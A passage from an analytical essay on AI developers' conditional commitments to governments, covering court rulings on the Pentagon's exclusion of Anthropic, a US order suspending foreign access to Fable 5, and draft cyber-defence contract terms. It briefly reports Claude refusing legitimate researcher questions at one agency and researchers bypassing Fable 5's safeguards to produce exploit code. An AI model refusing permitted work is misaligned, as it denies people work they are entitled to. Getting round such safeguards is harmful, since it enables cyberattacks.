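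On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). It did not matter that Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery, because the company could train restrictions into it beforehand. At the hearing in May, Katsas had said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

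The majority asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the majority thought supported his conclusion. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms.

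The district court gives a milder account of what are probably the same incidents. In the first, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a software supplier. The company took no action, and Amodei told the department before the exclusion that Anthropic had no objection. The incidents show that a model can refuse legitimate work and that a supplier's staff may have doubts about an operation, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere with one.

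The majority also accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available (National Law Review, 2026). The department could have checked each of its systems for places where Claude's restrictions mattered, but this would have been slow, expensive and uncertain, and the judges accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break". They excused his failure to hear from Anthropic first because a hearing would not have changed his decision. War with Iran had begun within days of the dispute, which made the claim of urgency easier to accept.

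On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. In the extract published by Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas points out that the department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on military AI, and it acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

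Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith. She did not need to decide the free speech question because, in her view, the law did not authorise the exclusion.

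### Where the rulings conflict

The two courts can both be right about the statutes, since one law requires an adversary and the other covers any person. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic had no bad motive. The courts disagree about why the government acted. The order of events cannot settle this because the department had tolerated both Anthropic's advocacy and its limits for years, and Amodei then refused the new terms in a public statement, so the refusal and the speech happened at the same time.

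The scope of the punishment is better evidence of retaliation. A contract dispute can explain why the department excluded Anthropic from its own supply chain, the measure before the appeals court. It does not explain well why the president told every civilian agency to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. Lin was also judging those measures, and her finding that they were retaliatory seems the more convincing.

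The appeals ruling could apply to many other suppliers. The National Law Review suggests that a software company could count as a risk because it can cut off a customer who does not pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the case of a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. A supplier cannot enforce any condition without some power to withhold its product, and under this ruling that power may be a reason to exclude the supplier.

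Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision before finding reasons for it, and that AI companies will be reluctant to build safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for doing so (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

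Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the California injunction still blocks the measures that Lin reviewed. The exclusion under the 2018 act stands, but it applies to the department and its contractors' work for it, not to the whole federal government.

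### How the cases compare

| | Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry | Anthropic and the US Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | No mass surveillance of civilians | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare |
| What the supplier could verify | Storage volumes and use of AI services, but not content | Almost nothing about use, though both sides could read the proposed contract |
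| Who found the breach or dispute | Journalists, with sources outside Microsoft | Neither side had to find it, because it arose in negotiations |
| Cost to the supplier | Revenue from the disabled services | Pentagon business, and possibly billions of dollars in other revenue |
| Cost to the customer | One unit lost some services and had to move its data | Removing Claude from all its systems within 180 days |
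| Substitutes | Reportedly Amazon's cloud | OpenAI and other suppliers |

Microsoft was responding to a suspected breach of terms the ministry had already accepted. Anthropic did not accuse the Pentagon of breaking its limits, and it could hardly have known of a breach because it had no access to the department's prompts. The Pentagon rejected the limits themselves, so the case provides little evidence about whether Anthropic could have detected a violation or would have acted on one.

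The Pentagon's refusal also does not show whether it planned to use Claude in either of the forbidden ways. In the earlier screening example, a well-governed partner accepted a condition because it gave up little by complying. Here, the Pentagon would have had to accept that a supplier could restrict lawful military operations. A department might refuse on that principle alone, whether or not it planned mass surveillance.

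Anthropic's stand was expensive because its customer could retaliate. The company estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers told it they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. These figures come from Anthropic's own evidence, and Lin's injunction prevented much of the damage. The appeals court noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

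In the inspection game, a guarantor that would lose by withdrawing does not enforce its conditions. Anthropic still kept its limits, which it said were part of why its founders created the company. Microsoft's decision was easier because it could disable a few services and keep the rest of the relationship, and its own employees were pressing it to act.

The harm to each customer depended on how easily it could replace what it lost. Stored recordings are the same on any company's cloud, so the Israeli unit had little to lose beyond the trouble of moving them. AI models are less interchangeable. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, but American officials were still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model because of its hacking ability. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Mythos in April, a month after Hegseth declared the company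 a risk.

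## How an AI developer could write conditional commitments

A developer can settle some of these questions in the contract, before a customer depends on its models. Suppose an American developer agrees to supply a foreign ministry with models for cyber defence, to find and repair weaknesses in the country's hospitals, power grid and government networks. The developer can read the laws that govern the ministry but cannot verify who actually gives the orders there. It has to decide which help it will continue whatever it later learns, and which help it may withdraw.

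### What the developer's own government can stop

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and vetted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

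Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the order removed little danger, but customers lost both models for more than two weeks.

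| Customers | What happened to their access |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 users everywhere, including Americans | Lost it on 12 June, and began to get it back on 1 July |
| Selected US organisations using Mythos 5 | Lost it on 12 June, and could get it back from 26 June |
| Other Mythos 5 partners, American and foreign | Lost it on 12 June, and were still waiting on 30 June |
| Users of Anthropic's older models | No interruption |

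*US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that more than 100 American organisations were due to get Mythos 5 back first, but the government did not publicly explain how it chose them. The ministry in the example would have been in the third row. Better identity checks could have spared American customers the loss of access, but not a foreign government.

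Anthropic had promised these customers very little. It gives 60 days' notice when it retires a model, but its standard terms let it stop service immediately if the law forbids it to serve a customer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that most agreements with AI providers contain such broad provisions. The Star reports in *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) that Legion, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the US government over the loss of Fable 5. Legion would have had little to claim from Anthropic under the standard terms.

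The risk continued after 1 July because the US government, in the letter lifting the controls, reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", as Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* reports. A foreign customer's access therefore depends partly on how Anthropic behaves towards Washington, which the customer cannot see or control.

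Buying from two American developers helps less than it seems to. Suppose each is unavailable 4% of the time. If their failures were independent, the ministry would have neither 0.16% of the time. If half of each developer's failures came from government orders that stopped both, the figure would be about 2%. The second case is plausible, since OpenAI also delayed the full launch of a model that June.

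### Terms for a cyber defence contract

The table gives one way to divide the developer's promises. All of them hold only as far as the law allows.

| What the developer offers | What it depends on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of security flaws | Nothing | No decision needed |
| 180 days' notice before it ends supply for business reasons | Nothing | No decision needed |
| An older model that the ministry runs on its own computers | Nothing | No decision needed |
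| Current model on the developer's servers | Use only on systems the ministry is entitled to test | The developer, with an appeal to arbitrators |
| Current model with fewer safeguards | A yearly outside assessment | Assessors whom both sides accept |
| Uninterrupted access to the newest model | Not offered | |
| A certificate that the ministry is well governed | Not offered | |
| Help with counter-attacks | Not offered | |

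The first three rows are the core of a guarantee with conditional extras. Warnings belong there because they require little from the developer and protect patients and electricity customers, who have no say in how the ministry behaves. But a spy agency could use a warning about an unrepaired flaw to break into anyone else who uses the same software. The developer can reduce this danger by waiting until the software's maker has a repair ready, then warning all its partners on the same day. A badly governed ministry could still attack organisations that are slow to install the repair. If criminals are already using the flaw, the developer should immediately send instructions for blocking the attack, with as little technical detail as possible.

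The ministry may also worry that the US government will hear about misuse first. After the June order, Anthropic promised to tell the US government quickly about significant misuse of its models and to show it threat reports before publishing them. The contract could set a maximum delay between telling the US government and telling the ministry, although the US government could still order secrecy.

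A 180-day notice period gives the ministry time to test a replacement and retrain its staff. It should apply only when the developer leaves for its own reasons, such as retiring a product. Otherwise, a ministry caught attacking journalists would have another 180 days to continue. After a serious violation, the developer could suspend the current model the same day, because the older one would still be running.

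Access to the older model makes an exit orderly and reduces what an adversary gains by tricking the developer into suspending the ministry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious attack succeeds 10% of the time when the ministry has the current model, 30% when it has only the older one, and 60% when it has neither. Suspension would then raise the adversary's chance of success by 20 percentage points if the ministry kept the older model, and by 50 if it didn't.

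The developer has to deliver this model when the contract begins, since an export order could forbid delivery later. It also has to give up any means of switching the model off, or its government could order it to use them. The developer then cannot stop the ministry from retraining the model for attacks or giving it to another state. Supplying a model whose hacking ability is already widely available would limit the harm, but that model would be worse at stopping attackers who have newer models.

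The hardest objection to the core commitments is that defensive help can free people for other work. If the model does the job of 50 security engineers, a ministry can move those engineers to a unit that spies on the opposition. No condition on the model's use would prevent this. The developer has to judge whether protecting hospitals is worth that risk, and it should refuse contracts with some governments from the start.

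#### Conditions on use

Access to the current model depends on the ministry's conduct because the developer can see some of that conduct on its own servers. The ministry would register the computers it runs or has permission to test, and prove its right to each one. The developer's logs would record every computer the model contacted.

Suppose the developer uses the logs to catch 60% of ministries that attack computers outside their list, and wrongly suspends 2% of the others. Ministries that comply then keep their access 98% of the time, and violators keep it 40% of the time. By the earlier inequality, if a violation is worth 2 to the ministry's leaders, access must be worth at least 2/0.58, or about 3.4, to deter it.

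A careful violator would not let the model contact the target. It could copy the target's software into its own laboratory, ask the model to find the flaws there, and carry out the attack with other tools. This would look like ordinary defensive research. If the logs caught only 10% of violators, access would have to be worth 25. The condition therefore works only against careless or impulsive misuse, and the developer should not claim that it does more.

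When a request looks suspicious, the developer should at first block only that request, since the cause may be a mistake. A suspension should come with a written reason and a quick appeal, decided by a majority of the arbitrators.

#### Where outsiders have to assess the ministry

A ministry that defends networks needs a model that will look for flaws, and safeguards designed for the public interfere with that work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. The filter it added after the Amazon report stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags routine coding work more often. A serious cyber defence team would soon ask for a version with fewer safeguards.

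With that version, the developer has to care who is in charge. Assessors would ask who can authorise the AI's use, who can stop them, and whether the ministry has punished anyone for misusing it. They would read the files inside the ministry and give the developer only their answers, so that it did not collect military secrets it might leak. The developer should not do the assessment itself, because it has no right to enter the ministry and earns money if the assessment is favourable.

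The assessors would mostly see the official chain of command and may miss orders that the president's brother gives by telephone. A ministry would also prefer friendly assessors, as Azerbaijan's government preferred friendly election observers. The contract can limit the damage from a mistaken pass by restricting the model to named staff and ending access after a year unless the ministry passes again. A ministry that refuses assessment, perhaps for good security reasons, would keep everything else.

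#### Promises to leave out

The June order is reason enough not to promise uninterrupted access to the newest model. If the developer certified good governance, it would be claiming knowledge it doesn't have, and the ministry could show the certificate to critics at home. A promise to help with counter-attacks would be a full security guarantee. Investigators often struggle to establish who carried out a cyberattack, so the ministry could draw the developer into a conflict by blaming a rival.

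A ministry may reply that it needs continuity most from the contract, and that another supplier will promise it. The developer could offer compensation instead. If there is a 5% chance each year of a government order and the developer pays 20 when one comes, the promise costs it an average of 1 a year, which it can add to the price. But an order would probably affect all its foreign customers at once. With 100 such contracts, the developer would collect 100 a year for this cover and then owe 2,000 just as its sales stopped. It could limit the offer to a few customers or buy insurance. Compensation also creates some moral hazard, because a ministry that expects to be paid has less reason to keep its older model working.

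### Proposals for guaranteed access

A government may be able to bargain for stronger promises than a single ministry could. Forethought, a research organisation studying the effects of advanced AI, has published a plan for "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. Forethought expects American companies to develop AI that far exceeds human abilities, and worries that the United States could then leave its allies behind or dominate them. It suggests, among other things, that these countries host secure data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access to the best models. The companies would also gain, because having computers abroad would strengthen their position if their own government threatened them.

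The host could count the chips and meter the electricity. The developer would have to check that the host's intelligence service was not stealing the models, and the host would have to check that it was getting the same model that American customers get. Either side could end the deal, since the developer could stop sending new models and the host could seize the building.

A data centre abroad would not have avoided the June order, which applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. It would have helped only if the fear of losing it had made Washington hesitate. Forethought recognises that Washington may be the problem and suggests two more sources of pressure. Middle powers could threaten to supply chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of to the United States. Much later, they could demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centres if they lost access.

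The threat to turn to China could backfire. A rival offer strengthens a partner's position, but Washington will hesitate to send its most sensitive models to a country that is openly prepared to work with China. The kill switch, like any drastic penalty, is hard to threaten credibly over a limited dispute. A government that lost access for 19 days over a disputed security report would be very unlikely to destroy an ally's data centres in response.

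*Sharing the AI Windfall* describes the same bargain from the American side. The United States could give allies monitored access to advanced models that are not sold publicly, in return for action at home to prevent the spread of AI that works as a weapon. It could also offer security assurances or, in extreme cases, protection under its nuclear umbrella. To control the risk, it could share models one to three generations old, limit their speed, or provide them over the internet so it could cut off access at any time.

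Monitoring would show the United States how allies used its models, but not whether they were preventing proliferation. An ally's export law is easy to read, but whether its police investigate a well-connected company is a question about governance and is harder to answer. The ally would probably want to do its own reporting. Under the proposal, an international inspectorate could do the evaluation instead, or the parties could evaluate one another.

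The power to withdraw is also unequal. Suppose an ally has to close a research programme worth 10 to it in return for access worth 3 a year. If there is a 20% chance each year that the United States ends the access, it would last five years on average and be worth 15, so the ally accepts. At 40%, it would last two and a half years on average and be worth 7.5, so the ally refuses. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends small, reversible steps for this reason. If the ally only paused its programme and lost 2 a year by doing so, it would gain 1 for each year the deal lasted and could restart the programme when the deal ended. But the United States would get less of what it wanted, because the ally could restart easily.

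*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, allied democracies and the leading companies build the model together, sharing the cost of a huge computing cluster on American soil. The project could then send the finished model to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt it and offer it to local users. An international agency would check that the licensed bodies did not copy the model or train it to do dangerous things, as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that power stations do not divert nuclear fuel.

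This gives allies more security than access over the internet, because a licensed body that holds the model can keep using it after a quarrel. The agency would watch the licensed bodies closely, but it could not tell which politician had ordered a particular use. Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions and consult the allies. Unhappy allies could leave, but by then their money would be in a cluster guarded by American security services. He notes that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

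| Proposal | Easiest thing to verify | Hardest thing to verify | Who can withdraw most cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host data centres in return for access | Chips and electricity | That the host gets the best model and does not steal it | The developer or its government, by sending no new models |
| Monitored access in return for preventing proliferation | How the ally uses the model | Whether the ally enforces its own laws | The United States |
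| Licensed access within an allied project | Whether licensed bodies copy or retrain the model | Who orders its use | The United States, which controls the cluster |

In all three designs, the partner contributes early and gets much of its return later, from a party that can stop providing it. Belfield's design does the most to correct this, because the partner ends up with a working model.

### How a stronger party can make its promises believable

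Patell and Guest (2026) study an extreme version of this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An unconvinced adversary might attack first.

Such a promise must hold through two kinds of change. The balance of power may shift, so that a penalty that deters the United States today no longer does. Its intentions may also change, because new people take office or power changes the people already there. A ministry that depends on a developer faces milder forms of both. The developer may become so rich that no contract penalty would deter it, and a new chief executive may not share the old one's priorities.

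Spending money to show good faith does not help much. Suppose a contract is worth 3 to any developer, and an opportunist could later gain another 5 by breaking it, perhaps by selling scarce computing power to someone else. If the ministry first makes the developer pay 2 for a local office, an honest developer is left with 1 and an opportunist with 6, so the opportunist has more reason to pay. Similarly, in Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive state will accept any up-front loss that a restrained one would, because it has more to gain from being trusted.

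A penalty works if it falls only on a party that breaks its promise and is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. With a deposit of 6, the opportunist would get 3 by keeping the contract and 3 + 5 − 6 = 2 by breaking it. But if the gain rose from 5 to 20, the same deposit would no longer deter a breach. A deposit set as a share of the developer's revenue would keep pace with the gain better than a fixed sum.

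Patell and Guest suggest that the United States deposit AI chips in a country it does not control. The United States would keep using the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Forethought's data centres would work similarly, except that the partner itself would hold the deposit. A partner hosting chips worth 6 would have a reason to claim that the developer broke the contract, so a neutral country would be a better host.

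The contract also has to say what happens if the two sides disagree about a breach. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could report a serious violation, and United Nations sanctions would then return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A contract could copy this by having the deposit go to the ministry unless arbitrators voted within 60 days to stop it. A developer that stalled the arbitration would then lose the deposit, but a false accusation would also succeed if the arbitrators failed to act.

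The surest promise is one the developer has made itself unable to break, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Their examples, such as AI that always refuses to help attack other countries, are extremely hard to build and verify. Forethought makes a similar proposal but admits that it could fully bind the United States only if Americans permanently gave up power to the AI. The older model in the cyber defence contract is a small foreclosure guarantee. Something much like it already exists, since Anthropic cannot shut down the models it has supplied to the Pentagon. The ministry can check its own guarantee by disconnecting the computers from the internet and seeing whether the model still works.

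Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the other side is uncertain. An adversary that thinks an American attack is possible but unlikely may need only a little reassurance, and the promise may have to last only until the balance of power changes again. A ministry is in an even easier position, because it doesn't need to trust the developer completely as long as relying on the developer is better than the alternatives for the next few years.

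### How a partner can check the developer

Developers have an uneven record on promises that nobody enforces. In 2023, some AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was a little over 50%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their models' weights.

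A low score may mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise but published nothing about it, which is especially likely with security. An outsider reading company websites cannot tell which. A ministry therefore has reason to make the contract require evidence as well as the promise. For example, a developer that promises to protect the ministry's data should also promise to show an auditor how it does so.

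Outsiders learn more when the developer lets them test its models. Anthropic says that before it released Fable 5, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, although Amazon's researchers found the narrower method that led to the June order. The US Commerce Department's testers have since examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they consider both extremely strong.

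A ministry that read only this would be relying on Anthropic's account of the results. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its most advanced models, with staff to help test them. A foreign ministry could ask for the same in its contract, or nominate a testing institute it trusts. The testers should report directly to the ministry so that the developer cannot leave out an awkward finding.

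Such tests would show whether the models and their safeguards work, but not whether the developer keeps its promises to a foreign ministry. A group of partner governments could pay an evaluator to check a few of those promises, such as sending security warnings to all of them on the same day or giving foreign customers the same model as American ones. The evaluator would need the developer's permission to enter, so the partners should ask for it before they sign, while the developer still wants the contract.

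The ministry can check other promises without inspecting the company. It can keep a private set of test problems and run them on every new version, as the Pentagon does with Claude, to see whether the model has become worse at the work the ministry needs. Once a year, it could stop using the developer's servers for a day and defend its networks with the older model alone. This would test whether its staff could manage if an order from Washington or a dispute with the developer forced them to rely on that model.
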